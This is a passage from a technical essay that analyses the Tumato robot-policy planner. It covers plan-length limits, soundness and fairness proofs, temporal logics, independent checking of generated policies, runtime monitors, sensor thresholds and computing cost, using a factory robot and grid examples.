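| Workstation 1 | low | on | 8 |
| Charger | low | off | 7 |
| Charger | low | on | none |
| Charger | ok | on | none |

A good way to start is to list the actions whose preconditions hold in one of the reported states, along with their possible next states. In the first row, the robot may no longer go to the charger because it is loaded, but it may go to workstation 2. Since an action is available, the problem must lie later in the plan. The robot has to move to workstation 2, deliver, stop the conveyor, return to the corridor, move to the charger and charge. This takes six steps, one more than the limit allows.

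Raising the limit to 8 solves the first five states. The robot then delivers its workpiece before it recharges, which the engineer may not want when the battery is low. Vermaelen and Holvoet write that the solver will find a sound and complete policy if one exists, but the example shows that this can only apply to policies whose plans fit within the limit.

The limit can also affect how the robot restores safety. In the second row, a limit of 6 would leave only plans that begin by driving to workstation 2 while the belt is still running. A limit of 7 or more also allows the robot to stop the belt first, and the planner chooses that option because it is quicker.

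The last two states remain unsolvable however long the plan is, because no single step from them satisfies both state rules. As future work, Vermaelen and Holvoet propose allowing several steps.

Until then, the engineer can exclude both states by assuming they never occur. No listed effect leads to them, since a loaded robot never drives to the charger and the belt is always off there. But a person could put a workpiece on a charging robot and start its belt by mistake, and the policy would then have no entry for the robot's state.

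A reaction rule that forbids a loaded robot to move to the charger would be better than the new state rule. It has the same effect during normal operation, but if someone loads the robot at the charger, the robot no longer has to become safe in a single step. It can stop its belt first and then charge or leave. The limit must still be 8, because a loaded robot with a low battery at workstation 1 has to deliver its load before it can recharge.

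## What the generated policy guarantees and where the proof stops

If Tumato finds a plan for each of the factory robot's 32 states, it returns a policy that Vermaelen and Holvoet call sound and complete, meaning it obeys every rule in the specification and has an entry for every valid state. Both properties concern single entries in a table, but a short proof connects them to what the robot does over a whole day, which is what people on the factory floor care about.

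### From single steps to endless runs

Let V be the set of valid states and R the set of states that satisfy all the state rules. For a state s in V, let Out(s) be the set of next states that the specification lists for the actions in the policy's entry for s. If the entry contains no action, Out(s) contains only s. The proof needs two conditions:

- *Safety*: Out(s) ⊆ R for every s in V.
- *Closure*: Out(s) ⊆ V for every s in V.

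A run of the model is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … where s₀ is in V and each later state sᵢ₊₁ is in Out(sᵢ). The claim is that every state from s₁ onwards satisfies the state rules.

Since s₀ is valid, the policy has an entry for it, and s₁ belongs to Out(s₀). The safety condition ensures that s₁ satisfies the rules, and the closure condition ensures that s₁ is valid, so the policy has an entry for it too. The same reasoning applies to s₂ and, by induction, to every later state.

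The starting state may break the rules, for example if someone switches the robot on in the corridor while its belt is running. Reaction rules hold even in that state, because they restrict the actions in the policy's entry for it.

In eight of the factory robot's 32 states, the belt is on while the robot is in the corridor or at the charger, which violates the conveyor rule. From any starting state, the robot's first step takes it to one of the other 24 states, and it stays among them. Each policy entry can have at most three listed outcomes, so at most 96 single steps need checking, however long the robot operates.

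The proof also covers outside disturbances. If someone turns the belt on while the robot is in the corridor, the resulting state counts as a new s₀, and the next state is safe again. Each disturbance therefore adds at most one unsafe state to the sequence, but nothing limits the number of disturbances.

Some events that the specification omits are harmless for the same reason. If the battery runs low during a trip, for example, the next state is outside Out(s), because no listed action drains the battery. But the conveyor rule uses only the location and the belt. If a listed outcome satisfies this rule, the same outcome with a low battery does too, and the policy has an entry for it. An engineer can therefore ignore unlisted changes to a variable as long as no state rule uses that variable and every resulting state is valid.

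### A grid with no complete policy

The closure condition holds automatically when all combinations of values are valid, as they are for the factory robot, so it is easy to overlook. It matters once an engineer declares that some states never occur.

Vermaelen and Holvoet use the example of a 5 × 5 grid whose dangerous outer cells surround a 3 × 3 block. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the block's left side and must reach the middle of its right side, two cells away, as in their smaller example. Suppose also that any move may drift diagonally, so a move to the right always reaches the next column but may end one row too high or too low.

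The first move to the right is safe, since all three cells it can reach lie within the block. From the centre, a second move to the right also satisfies the state rule, but it may end in a corner of the block. Every move from a corner may end in an outer cell, so a robot that drifts into a corner has no permitted move.

A planner would accept this route if it planned only from the starting cell and checked only whether the next cell is dangerous. Tumato requires an entry for every valid state, so it also tries to plan from the corner, finds no plan, and reports the failure.

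The engineer might respond by assuming that the robot is never in a corner. That only moves the problem, because a cell is useful only if the robot has a move whose every outcome lies in a cell with an entry. Removing the cells that fail this test, and repeating the test with those that remain, gives the following result:

| Round | Cells removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the four corners of the block | every move may end in an outer cell |
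| 2 | the centre | every move may end in a corner |
| 3 | the middle cells of the sides, except the destination | the only permitted move may end in the centre |

Only the destination remains, where the robot no longer has to move. The direction of the drift doesn't change this result. If the robot drifts by one row and stays in its old column, the corners are removed first, then the middle cells of the sides, and finally the centre.

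The robot could stand still in any of these cells and remain safe forever, but it would never reach its destination. Under the listed effects, no policy can both keep the robot safe and get it from the starting cell to its destination. Vermaelen and Holvoet still print a policy for the grid, but it relies on assumptions that exclude the cells without safe actions. Excluding the corners contradicts the specification, which lists drift as a possible outcome. To be consistent, the engineer would have to assume that the robot never drifts into a corner, which removes part of the uncertainty that the example was meant to show.

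The exclusion works on a slightly larger floor, a 6 × 6 grid with diagonal drift. The inner block has 16 cells, and each of the 12 that are not corners has a move that cannot end in a corner. A policy that uses only such moves keeps the robot out of the corners, provided the robot does not start in one. The destination must be one of the four central cells, because every way of reaching an edge cell of the block risks a corner or an outer cell.

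Vermaelen and Holvoet do not explain how Tumato handles assumptions, so it is unclear whether the planner rejects a move that may end in an excluded state. An engineer can ensure that it does by writing the exclusion both as an assumption about where the robot starts and as a state rule about where it may go. In the 5 × 5 grid, the state rule would leave the centre without a permitted move, and Tumato would report this.

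A proof about the model alone requires policy entries only for states that the robot can reach. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2025) sometimes describe completeness as covering every possible state and sometimes as covering "all reachable states". Entries for unreachable states matter only if a disturbance puts the robot in one, but that is when a robot without instructions would be most dangerous.

### Restoring safety in more than one step

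Tumato requires the robot to be safe after a single step, so it rejected the case of a loaded robot at the charger with its belt running, although two steps would have been enough to reach safety. Vermaelen reports that the factory case study revealed the need for longer recoveries. In 2025, he and Holvoet suggested letting the robot pass through less safe states temporarily, but warned that this trade-off needs careful examination.

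In the grid with diagonal drift, for example, only four of the 16 outer cells, the middle cell of each side, have a move that always ends inside the block. The other 12 cannot always recover in one step, so allowing several steps seems the obvious remedy.

Suppose the robot is in the top row, second cell from the left. Moving down should take it to the top-left corner of the inner block, but it may drift into the leftmost column. From there, moving right should take it to the same corner, but it may drift back to its starting cell. The robot could alternate between these two dangerous cells indefinitely, even though every move is a sensible attempt to leave them.

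There is therefore no number k for which the robot is certain to be safe after k steps of this kind. A planner that allows longer recoveries has two options. It can set a strict limit by requiring every listed outcome to bring the robot closer to safety. The induction would still hold, with "from s₁ onwards" replaced by "from s_k onwards", but the planner would still reject these two cells. Or it can require only the *intended* outcome to bring the robot closer. It would then find many more recoveries, but the robot would return to safety only eventually, assuming its actions do not fail forever. This would be a liveness guarantee, and a robot next to a staircase needs a safety guarantee.

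### Reaching the goal if actions do not fail forever

Tumato already relies on such an assumption for goals. The induction covers every listed outcome but does not show that the robot ever delivers anything. A loaded robot at workstation 2 may keep trying and failing to deliver without breaking a state rule.

In their 2025 paper, Vermaelen and Holvoet therefore add the *fairness assumption* that if the robot executes an action repeatedly, the nominal effect eventually occurs. They argue that Tumato's policies are *strong cyclic* under this assumption. Such a policy may lead the robot through the same states several times, but the robot always reaches the goal eventually.

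They argue by contradiction. Suppose the robot runs forever without reaching its goal. It has only finitely many states, so it must visit some of them infinitely often. Among these, take a state s that is closest to the goal according to some distance d. The nominal effect of the policy's action in s leads to a state s′ with

d(s′) < d(s)

The robot executes this action infinitely often. By fairness, the nominal effect also occurs infinitely often, so the robot visits s′ infinitely often. But s′ is closer to the goal than s, which contradicts the choice of s.

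The argument is sound if every entry reduces the distance. The loop between the corridor and workstation 2 would violate this condition, since no distance can decrease along both of its entries. The proof of strong cyclicity therefore depends on the undocumented constraints that are supposed to exclude such loops.

Fairness must also hold separately for each state in which the robot uses an action. For example, a robot might have to climb two ramps with the action "drive forward". It always manages the first ramp, but on the second it always slides back to the bottom of the first. "Drive forward" succeeds every other time, so its nominal effect occurs infinitely often, but the robot never reaches the top. We have to assume that driving forward eventually succeeds *on the second ramp*.

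In 2023, Vermaelen and Holvoet discussed a similar robot that may lack the force to move up a hill. They advised the developer to reconsider such an action, because either the model is inadequate or the robot's hardware or control needs changing. This is good advice, but the developer has to recognise the problem, because Tumato accepts the specification in either case.

### When fairness is plausible

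If each attempt has the same nonzero chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. For example, an action that works one time in ten has about a 0.5% chance of failing 50 times in a row. Fairness then holds with probability 1 whatever the value of p, which is a good reason to assume it in a planner that doesn't use probabilities. But fairness sets no deadline, so a robot that needs 50 attempts satisfies the guarantee as well as one that needs two.

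The assumption that attempts are independent is the weak point. If a pallet blocks workstation 1, it will probably still be there when the robot tries again a moment later. A failed trip leaves the empty robot in the same state as before, so it will keep trying until someone removes the pallet or its battery runs low. After recharging, it will return to the corridor and start again if the pallet is still there.

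The robot remains safe throughout, because the induction does not depend on fairness. But the robot delivers nothing, and Tumato's guarantee does not apply, because Vermaelen and Holvoet consider only fair actions and exclude adversarial ones. For the proof, a pallet that blocks every attempt has the same effect as an adversary.

As with a blocked belt, an engineer could add a variable that records whether workstation 1 is blocked, and permit the trip only when it is clear. Tumato would then find no plan for an empty robot while the workstation is blocked, so it would return no policy. Adding an action "call the operator", with "clear" as its nominal effect, makes planning possible again. The new specification still needs a fairness assumption, which is now that an operator eventually responds to repeated calls. This is easier to ensure than a pallet moving by itself, and the factory manager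 can see who is responsible for it.

Fairness also does not prevent events outside the specification from interrupting a goal. If the robot's battery is so worn that it runs low on every trip to workstation 2, charging becomes the active goal each time, and the loaded robot turns back as soon as it can. The robot never delivers its workpiece, even though every action has its nominal effect and each plan is correct.

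The delivery goal in the 2025 case study permits this behaviour because its low-battery exception lets the robot satisfy the formula by running out of charge. A stronger requirement from the same paper, G(F(loaded) and F(not loaded)), rules out the worn-battery case, because a robot that never unloads violates it. Vermaelen and Holvoet also list G(F(pickup)), but *pickup* stands for executing the action, so a robot that keeps trying forever but never gets hold of an object would satisfy it. An engineer who wants evidence of deliveries should therefore write the formula about the load, not the action.

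### What linear temporal logic leaves out

Vermaelen and Holvoet use LTL to explain Tumato's guarantees, but they acknowledge that it cannot capture everything. The effects of actions already cause difficulties. To allow for delay and failure, Vermaelen and Holvoet write

G(a → (a U (nominal effect or alternative effect or not a)))

In words, the robot continues the action until one of the listed effects occurs, unless it stops executing the action first.

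For the trip to workstation 1, this formula guarantees almost nothing. The alternative effect is that the robot is in the corridor, where it starts, so the formula is true from the first moment whether or not the robot ever arrives. The formula also allows an effect outside the list to occur first. A model checker would need a separate description of the possible next states, which the 2025 paper provides in another formula.

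The authors add that LTL cannot directly express the planner's bias towards nominal effects. In one sense this is true, since LTL has no way to mark one outcome as the intended one. But a developer can write the consequence of the bias as an assumption. For an entry that selects an action in state s, fairness means:

GF(s) → GF(s and X(nominal effect))

GF means "infinitely often". The factory robot needs this assumption for only five of its 32 entries if every entry begins a shortest plan: one for the trip to workstation 1, two for receiving and two for delivering, with the belt on or off.

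Dinh and Holvoet used a weaker assumption for their drone's take-off and landing, in which an action succeeds if the drone *keeps* executing it. That would also be enough for the factory robot, which repeats a failed action immediately, as long as nothing interrupts it. It would not be enough on the grid, because a robot that drifts into another row may need a different action there and so never execute one action long enough for the assumption to apply.

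LTL cannot express that something remains possible. In one model of the empty robot in the corridor, each trip to workstation 1 may succeed or fail, while in another, every trip fails. The only run of the second model, in which the robot tries forever, is also a run of the first. An LTL formula holds in a model if it holds in every run, so any formula that is true of the first model is also true of the second. Therefore, no LTL formula is true of exactly those models in which the robot can still reach the workstation.

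*Computation tree logic* (CTL) can express this. It is a branching-time logic, which means that its formulas refer to the different ways in which a run can continue from a given state. The operator A stands for "in every continuation" and E for "in some continuation". The formula

AG EF(Location = workstation 1)

means that wherever the robot gets to, some continuation still takes it to workstation 1. It is true of the first model and false of the second. Strong cyclic policies have this property for their goal, and fairness turns the possibility into a certainty.

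The CTL formula is slightly too permissive for Tumato because it also accepts a continuation that depends on a lucky accident. A developer can exclude such accidents by checking progress in a model that contains only nominal effects. If every entry selects a single action, each state in that model has exactly one next state, so LTL is sufficient again.

Vermaelen and Holvoet introduce branching time to handle safety, but it is more useful for goals, because the LTL formula for state rules, G(X(b)), already covers every listed effect. Standard LTL and CTL cannot express the planner's preference for the quickest way to restore safety, because their formulas cannot compare durations.

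### Should anyone check the finished policy?

Vermaelen and Holvoet consider a separate check unnecessary because the solver already enforces the rules. Their argument is convincing for the method itself. If the constraints express the specification correctly and the solver respects them, the policy obeys the rules, and a model checker would only confirm it. But the robot runs the policy that a particular program produces, and a mistake at any stage, from translating the specification to extracting the first step of each plan, could put a dangerous action into the table.

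Suppose, for example, that the translator omitted the alternative effect of the trip to workstation 1 and the engineer specified no durations. An empty robot in the corridor with a charged battery and a running belt could then go straight to workstation 1, where the belt is allowed to run, and pick up a workpiece in two steps, whereas stopping the belt first would take three. Tumato could select the trip and report the policy as sound, although a failed trip would leave the robot in the corridor with its belt still running.

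There is no evidence that Tumato contains this error, but the conveyor rule is easy to misapply. Vermaelen and Holvoet misapply it in their remark about driving to the charger with the belt on. The entry they print for that state does not show whether the planner makes the same mistake, because stopping the belt is quicker in any case.

An independent program could find out with little effort. It would read the specification and the finished table, and make three checks:

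| Check | Test | Example of a fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | every valid state has an entry | the planner skipped a state |
| Safety | each entry obeys the preconditions, resource limits and reaction rules, and each listed outcome is valid and satisfies the state rules | the translator lost an alternative effect |
| Progress | following nominal effects from any state leads to its active goal before a state repeats | two plans undo each other |

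None of these checks requires searching for a plan. The safety check goes through the table once. The progress check follows each entry's nominal outcome, or both nominal outcomes if the entry has two simultaneous actions. Even a table as long as the inspection drone's is small for a modern computer. A model checker would also work, as NuSMV did for that drone.

The checker must have its own code for reading the specification. If it reused Tumato's translator, it would also drop the alternative effect and accept the dangerous entry.

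Checking is harder when Tumato reports that a state has no solution, because there is no table to inspect. A second planner would have to repeat the search, or the solver would have to produce a proof. A wrong report of no solution would waste the engineer's time and might lead to an unnecessary change in the specification, but it would not put an unsafe policy on the robot.

Model checking can also test requirements that nobody wrote as a Tumato rule. In the earlier example, adding a goal to keep workstation 2 clear made the robot turn back before each delivery. The goals conflicted, so even a flawless planner might not have helped. A developer who used a model checker to test whether the robot always eventually delivers a workpiece would have received the loop as a counterexample.

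Holvoet's group once treated generated policies as suitable for model checking. In 2020, Dinh and Holvoet introduced decision policies as a common way to represent decision logic, "for example, being the result of advanced planning or learning processes", and then verified one. *Combining planning and model checking to get guarantees* (Tung Dinh, Cruz Torres and Holvoet, 2018), the companion to the original planner paper, also suggests that the planner's developers saw the two techniques as compatible.

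*Formal Verification for Safe AI-based Flight Planning for UAVs* (Bouchekir, Guzman Cancimance and colleagues, 2023) also verifies generated plans, in this case for drone flights. It calls a plan safe if the next planned action does not violate a constraint such as a no-fly zone, which is close to Tumato's requirement for a single step. It notes that ensuring safety can be complex, "depending on the method used to generate the plans". This supports part of Vermaelen and Holvoet's case, since a planner that enforces its rules leaves less to verify than one that ignores them.

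An independent check is worth running for a robot that works next to people because it takes little extra effort, even if omitting it would be more elegant. However, the check can only compare the policy with the specification. If the specification omits a possible outcome, or a sensor reports the wrong location, both Tumato and the checker will accept a policy that fails on the factory floor.

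## Running the policy on a real robot

A finished policy is a table, so the software that executes it can be simple. The monitoring module is harder to build because it has to represent a continuous world with the few discrete values of the state vector. Every guarantee about the policy is stated in terms of these values.

### The run-time loop

Dinh and Holvoet's drone updates its state vector at a fixed rate. When the vector changes, the drone looks up the new entry, stops any running action not listed there, and starts any listed action that isn't already running. Otherwise, the running actions continue.

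With an update every 100 milliseconds, a ten-second trip through the factory spans about 100 updates, and the location is "corridor" in nearly all of them. If someone switches on the belt halfway through, the state vector changes at the next update. The entry for the new state contains only one action, stopping the conveyor, so the robot stops driving and switches off the belt. This disturbance adds a single unsafe state in the proof, but on the factory floor that state lasts until the next update plus the time the belt needs to come to rest. A robot driving at 1 metre per second covers up to 10 centimetres before it begins to react.

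### Where to put the thresholds

An engineer has to choose the charge level at which the battery value changes from "ok" to "low". The robot may be at its farthest point from the charger when this happens, so the remaining charge must cover the trip back and some waiting behind people in the corridor. Tumato cannot detect a threshold that is too low, because the specification describes the battery only as "ok" or "low".

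The change back to "ok" needs a higher threshold than the change to "low". If both happened at 15%, the robot could reach the charger with 12%, charge to 15% and leave, and the value would drop to "low" again before it had delivered anything, without the robot breaking any rule. Vermaelen and Holvoet warn in a footnote that the module should report "ok" only after sufficient charging, since an earlier update shortens the robot's working cycles. With thresholds of 15% and 90%, the value at 50% depends on which threshold the battery crossed last. The monitoring module has to store this, although the policy has no memory. If someone restarts the robot at 50%, "low" is the safer initial value.

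The module also needs to report location carefully. If it reported "workstation 1" while the robot was still half a metre away, the policy could start the belt too early and drop the workpiece into the gap. The robot has infrared sensors near its conveyor for docking, and the module can wait for them to confirm the position. But a single noisy reading of "corridor" during a transfer would make the robot stop its belt, so the module should also require clear evidence that the robot has left the workstation.

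A threshold for obstacles must allow for the distance the robot travels before it stops. At speed v, with an update interval T and a braking deceleration b, the threshold d must satisfy

d ≥ vT + v²/(2b)

At 0.5 metres per second, with T = 0.1 seconds and b = 1 metre per second squared, this gives 17.5 centimetres. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) equip an inspection robot for nuclear sites with a separate safety program that stops it when its laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They verify the program with AJPF, but the 5 centimetres is part of the requirement, so the proof does not show that the robot can stop within that distance. With the interval and braking assumed here, it could do so only below about 0.23 metres per second.

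### Unknown values and finer locations

An extra value, "unknown", is useful when the module can tell that a reading is missing or that two sensors disagree. The inspection drone treats its obstacle detector as failed only after half a second without output, so at ten updates per second, the state vector may contain an outdated value for five updates. With a shorter limit, the drone would detect failures sooner, but it would also treat some brief delays as failures.

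If the engineer adds "unknown" as a value of the factory robot's conveyor variable, the conveyor rule treats an unknown belt like a running one, because it accepts only "off" in the corridor and at the charger. The engineer also has to change the precondition for stopping the conveyor, which currently requires the belt to be on. Otherwise, no action at the charger would satisfy the rule while the belt's state is unknown, and Tumato would return no policy. With the new precondition, a robot whose belt sensor has failed keeps sending the stop command and stays where it is until someone repairs the sensor.

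Vermaelen and Holvoet note that engineers can divide the location variable more finely if they need more detail. With *k* cells for the corridor, the factory robot has 8 × (3 + *k*) states:

| Location values | States |
|---|---|
| Corridor as one cell | 32 |
| Corridor as ten cells | 104 |
| Whole floor as a 20 × 20 grid | 3,200 |

Plans also get longer. Crossing ten cells takes about ten steps instead of one, so a maximum plan length of 5 is no longer enough, and the engineer has to list possible deviations for every cell. Splitting the corridor only where the robot should behave differently keeps the model smaller and the plans shorter. For example, adding a separate value for a place where people cross brings the total to 40 states.

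### A broken rule under a sound policy

Suppose the belt sensor is stuck and reads "off" even when the belt is running. The robot has a charged battery and is about to pick up a workpiece.

| Real situation | State vector (battery ok) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation 1, free, belt off | workstation 1, free, off | receive workpiece |
| Workstation 1, loaded, belt on | workstation 1, loaded, off | move to corridor |
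| Corridor, loaded, belt on | corridor, loaded, off | move to workstation 2 |
| Corridor, workpiece on the floor, belt on | corridor, free, off | move to workstation 1 |

The robot drives through the corridor with its belt running, drops the workpiece, and goes to fetch another. Every entry is correct for the state vector in its row, and every state vector satisfies the conveyor rule. The soundness proof applies to the middle column and doesn't cover the left column, where the hazard appears.

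Only the belt and location readings can cause this failure, because the conveyor rule uses these two variables and the battery and load values don't affect how an action changes them. An engineer with money for one extra sensor should therefore choose one that checks the belt or the location, such as a current sensor on the belt motor.

### Finding the cause in the logs

When a robot with a sound policy fails, a stuck sensor is one of three likely causes. To identify the cause, engineers need a timestamped log of the state vector and the running actions.

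| Cause | Example | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Misread state | belt sensor stuck at "off" | a change that no listed outcome explains, or nothing unusual |
| Outcome missing from the specification | workpiece falls off during a trip | a change that no listed outcome explains |
| Action that never succeeds | pallet blocks workstation 1 | the same state and action for many minutes |

The stuck belt sensor is easy to see in the trace. The specification lists three outcomes for receiving a workpiece, and none combines a loaded robot with a stationary belt, so the change from the first row to the second should be impossible. A fault is harder to detect if the module derives the belt's state from the last command instead of measuring it. If the switch jams after a stop command, the log contains the expected "off" while the belt keeps running. Detecting this error requires other evidence,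 such as the motor current.

When a workpiece falls off in the corridor, the load value changes from "loaded" to "free" during a trip, although trips have no listed effect on the load. A faulty load sensor would produce the same entry. To find out which happened, someone has to check the floor for a workpiece.

A log that records only changes may not show an action that never succeeds, so the software should also record how long each action has been running and how often the robot has tried it. If an action normally works nine times out of ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of five failures in a row is 1 in 100,000. An alarm after five failures would almost always indicate a lasting cause, such as the pallet. A finite log cannot disprove the fairness assumption, but it can show that the robot has missed a deadline.

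### Monitoring the assumptions

The entries in a Tumato policy do not change, so nobody has to check during operation whether they obey the rules. But a robot can still misread its state or encounter an outcome that the specification omits, and software can detect some of these failures while the robot is running. Run-time verification is therefore still useful, although Vermaelen and Holvoet wrote in 2025 that Tumato's guarantees eliminate the need for it.

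A *run-time monitor* receives events from the running system and checks them against a formal property. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), these monitors scale considerably better than verification before deployment but give weaker guarantees. One reason is that a monitor checks only the current execution.

Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, generate a monitor directly from the environment assumptions in a robot's specification. The monitor checks triplets of a state, the action the robot executed, and the next state. In their introductory example, a robot has to reach a loading area through an aisle, on the assumption that an obstacle stays in a neighbouring walkway. The obstacle moves into the aisle while the robot is still at its start, so the monitor can report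 the violation before the robot meets the obstacle.

A similar monitor for the factory robot could use the listed effects of its actions. It would detect the stuck belt sensor as soon as the state vector combined "loaded" with "off", before the robot left workstation 1. But it would also raise an alarm whenever the battery ran low, because that change is not a listed effect, so the engineer would have to permit it separately.

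Monitors also make errors. A monitor that checks ten times per second, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on each check, will raise about three in an eight-hour shift. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits each assumption into parts and looks for monitors with a known bound on their error. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016), Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues add a verification step before deployment to ensure that an alarm corresponds to a real violation, because input software may alter the data before a component receives it.

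Monitoring is especially relevant when a neural network works out the robot's situation from camera images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a method that calculates the weakest assumption about the network's output under which the rest of the system is safe. The paper considers it infeasible to verify formally that the output always meets this assumption, so the method checks during operation whether it does.

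After an alarm, the robot needs a safe response. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle that enters a safe-stop mode when its surroundings no longer match the model that a model checker verified. The factory robot could stop its motors and belt. A drone cannot switch off its motors in midair, so it needs a different response, such as hovering or landing.

### Blocking an unsafe command

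ROSMonitoring can intervene before a robot's action starts. The tool works with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software platform for robots. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends it to long-running actions such as navigation. The monitor intercepts each request and sends it to a separate program that checks the required properties. If the request violates one, the monitor keeps it from reaching the software that would execute it and returns a rejection so that the sender isn't left waiting for a reply. If the action has already started, the monitor has to cancel it.

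Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated mobile robot with an arm and a gripper. One of their properties, similar to the conveyor rule, is that the robot must not open its gripper while driving.

G(request to open gripper → not driving)

In the test, the robot carried a box for two metres and then received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and continued to its destination. In a second scenario, the monitor blocked an arm movement while the robot was driving, again without interrupting the trip. A third property permits driving only when the arm is folded or in its carrying position. The arm met this condition in both scenarios, so they did not test whether the monitor would block an unsafe trip.

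The monitor added a median of 5 to 17 milliseconds per action, depending on how much data the action produced. This made a benchmark of very short actions about 6.5 times slower, but it would hardly matter for a ten-second trip. The benchmark ran one action at a time, so it did not measure how long requests would wait if several robots shared a monitor.

On the factory robot, such a monitor could reject any request to enter the corridor while the belt is running. It would need a separate belt sensor, because the stuck one would give it the same wrong reading. The *Safe-ROS* prototype has this weakness, since its safety program uses the same laser data as the navigation software it supervises. Even with a separate sensor, the state vector would still contain "off", so the policy would keep selecting the trip and the monitor would keep rejecting it. The robot would stay safely at the workstation,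 but its log would look as if it kept attempting the trip and failing, so engineers should record rejections too.

### Adding an outcome and regenerating the policy

Once engineers confirm that an outcome is missing, they can add it to the specification and generate a new policy. Suppose the motion software reports that trips to workstation 2 sometimes fail and leave the robot in the corridor. The engineers add this as an alternative effect in one line. Tumato then forbids the trip while the belt is running, so stopping the belt becomes the only way to restore safety in the corridor. The new policy may well be identical to the old one, but its safety no longer depends on the durations in the file.

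Before adding a missing outcome, the engineer should rule out a misread state. If a faulty sensor briefly reads "on" in the corridor and the engineer lists this as a possible outcome of every trip, no trip satisfies the conveyor rule any more, and Tumato returns no policy. Because engineers generate the policy offline, they should take the robot out of service until the new policy is ready if the missing outcome affects a safety rule.

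Meng and Kress-Gazit automate this cycle on the robot itself. When their monitor detects that an assumption has been violated, the software relaxes it to allow what just happened. If the robot can then no longer guarantee its task, the software searches for a new skill, such as a route through the walkway, and synthesises a new strategy. They demonstrated the method on a Hello Robot Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, in a factory-like setting.

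Searching for new skills takes a lot of computation, so *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose the skills and uses formal methods to check them. The researchers ran three trials for each of 12 assumption violations across four simulated workspaces, including a laundry and an emergency room. The method succeeded in 35 of the 36 trials. In the smallest workspace, it took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for the older method. In the three larger ones, the older method never finished within its 50-minute limit.

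A robot would still have to wait somewhere safe for a minute or more during such a repair. The formal check covers only the discrete model, so a proposed route that is correct in the model may be too narrow for the real robot. The relaxed assumption allows only the change the robot has just observed, so an obstacle that moves somewhere else can trigger another repair.

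## Computing cost, scale and evidence from use

An engineer who corrects a specification has to wait while Tumato generates the whole policy again, which takes a few seconds for the factory robot. The wait for a more complicated robot is harder to estimate, because Vermaelen and Holvoet's 2023 paper contains only two timings.

### Two measurements

Vermaelen and Holvoet used a computer with a 1.6 GHz dual-core Intel Core i5 processor and call their results preliminary. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

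| | Factory robot | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid states | 32 | 2,688 |
| Actions | 8 | 18 |
| Time to generate the policy | 2–3 s | about 75 s |
| Constraints, at first and at most | 518 and 5,266 | 1,130 and 5,545 |
| Decision variables, at first and at most | 823 and 8,487 | 1,787 and 8,911 |
| Time per state | 63–94 ms | 28 ms |

Memory use was negligible in both cases. Vermaelen and Holvoet do not say what kind of robot the larger model describes, how long its plans may be or how many alternative effects it has.

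The larger model has 84 times as many states but takes only 25 to 38 times as long. A fixed start-up time could explain this. If Tumato needed 1.6 seconds to start and then 27 milliseconds per state, it would take about 2.5 seconds for the small model and 75 seconds for the large one. But a straight line fits any two measurements, so this does not show that the time grows linearly with the number of states.

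The largest CSPs are almost the same size in both models, so the larger model takes longer mainly because Tumato has to solve more CSPs.

The constraint counts also suggest how Tumato stops plans from undoing each other. It added about 4,400 constraints for 2,688 states and about 4,700 for 32. If it made later plans follow the entries of earlier ones, it would probably have added many more for the larger number of states. The counts fit better if the planner starts with short plans and lengthens them, although going from one step to five should then have increased the factory robot's constraints about fivefold, and they increased about tenfold.

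### What another variable costs

Adding a two-valued variable doubles the number of valid states, and therefore the number of CSPs Tumato has to solve, unless the engineer excludes some of the new combinations by assumption. The next table projects this doubling for the larger model, using its measured rate of 28 milliseconds per state.

| Two-valued variables added | Valid states | Estimated time |
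|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,688 | 75 s (measured) |
| 5 | 86,016 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 2.8 million | 21 hours |
| 15 | 88 million | 28 days |
| 20 | 2.8 billion | 2.5 years |

The estimates are probably too low, because every new variable also makes each CSP larger. More processors would help only a little, since even sixteen sharing the work perfectly would let the engineer add just four more variables in the same time. And the CSPs are not fully independent, because their plans must not conflict.

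Longer plans also increase computing time. With the factory floor divided into a 20 × 20 grid, the robot's 3,200 states would take about 90 seconds at the same rate, but this estimate is of little use because it doesn't account for longer plans. The original factory model allows only five steps, while a robot that cannot move diagonally needs 38 moves to travel between opposite corners of the 20 × 20 grid. Each CSP would therefore have more than seven times as many steps.

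Unpredictable actions add much less. In a simple encoding, the conveyor rule adds 60 constraints to a five-step plan, and doubling the number of outcomes would add another 60. Tumato's own CSPs for this robot have more than 5,000 constraints. This supports Vermaelen and Holvoet's view that their planner copes well with nondeterminism, but they did not test it directly by timing one model with different numbers of alternative effects.

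### Several robots

More than one robot can work on the demonstration factory's floor. In their 2025 paper on LTL, Vermaelen and Holvoet write that Tumato's planning structure inherently supports multiple robots, and that the necessary computing power is readily available because planning happens offline. They give no timings for multi-robot planning.

A joint policy for two factory robots with 32 states each needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, one for every combination of states. Three robots need 32,768 entries and four need more than a million. At the larger model's rate, Tumato would take about half a minute for two robots, 15 minutes for three and 8 hours for four.

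Separate policies would take much less computation. Each robot could have its own policy, with the other robot's location as an additional variable, so two robots would need only 128 entries each. But in each robot's model, no action changes the other robot's location, so each policy is computed as if the other robot stood still. Suppose a state rule forbids the two robots from being at workstation 1 together. If both are waiting in the corridor, the policies may send them to workstation 1 at the same moment and cause a collision, even though each policy is sound in its own model.

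The engineer could add the other robot's movements to every action as alternative effects. Then neither robot may drive to workstation 1 while the other is in the corridor, because the other might arrive there too. Tumato would find no plan for an empty robot in this situation and return no policy. To solve this, the engineer would have to let a robot reserve the workstation, which requires at least one more variable.

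### Comparison with the drone benchmark

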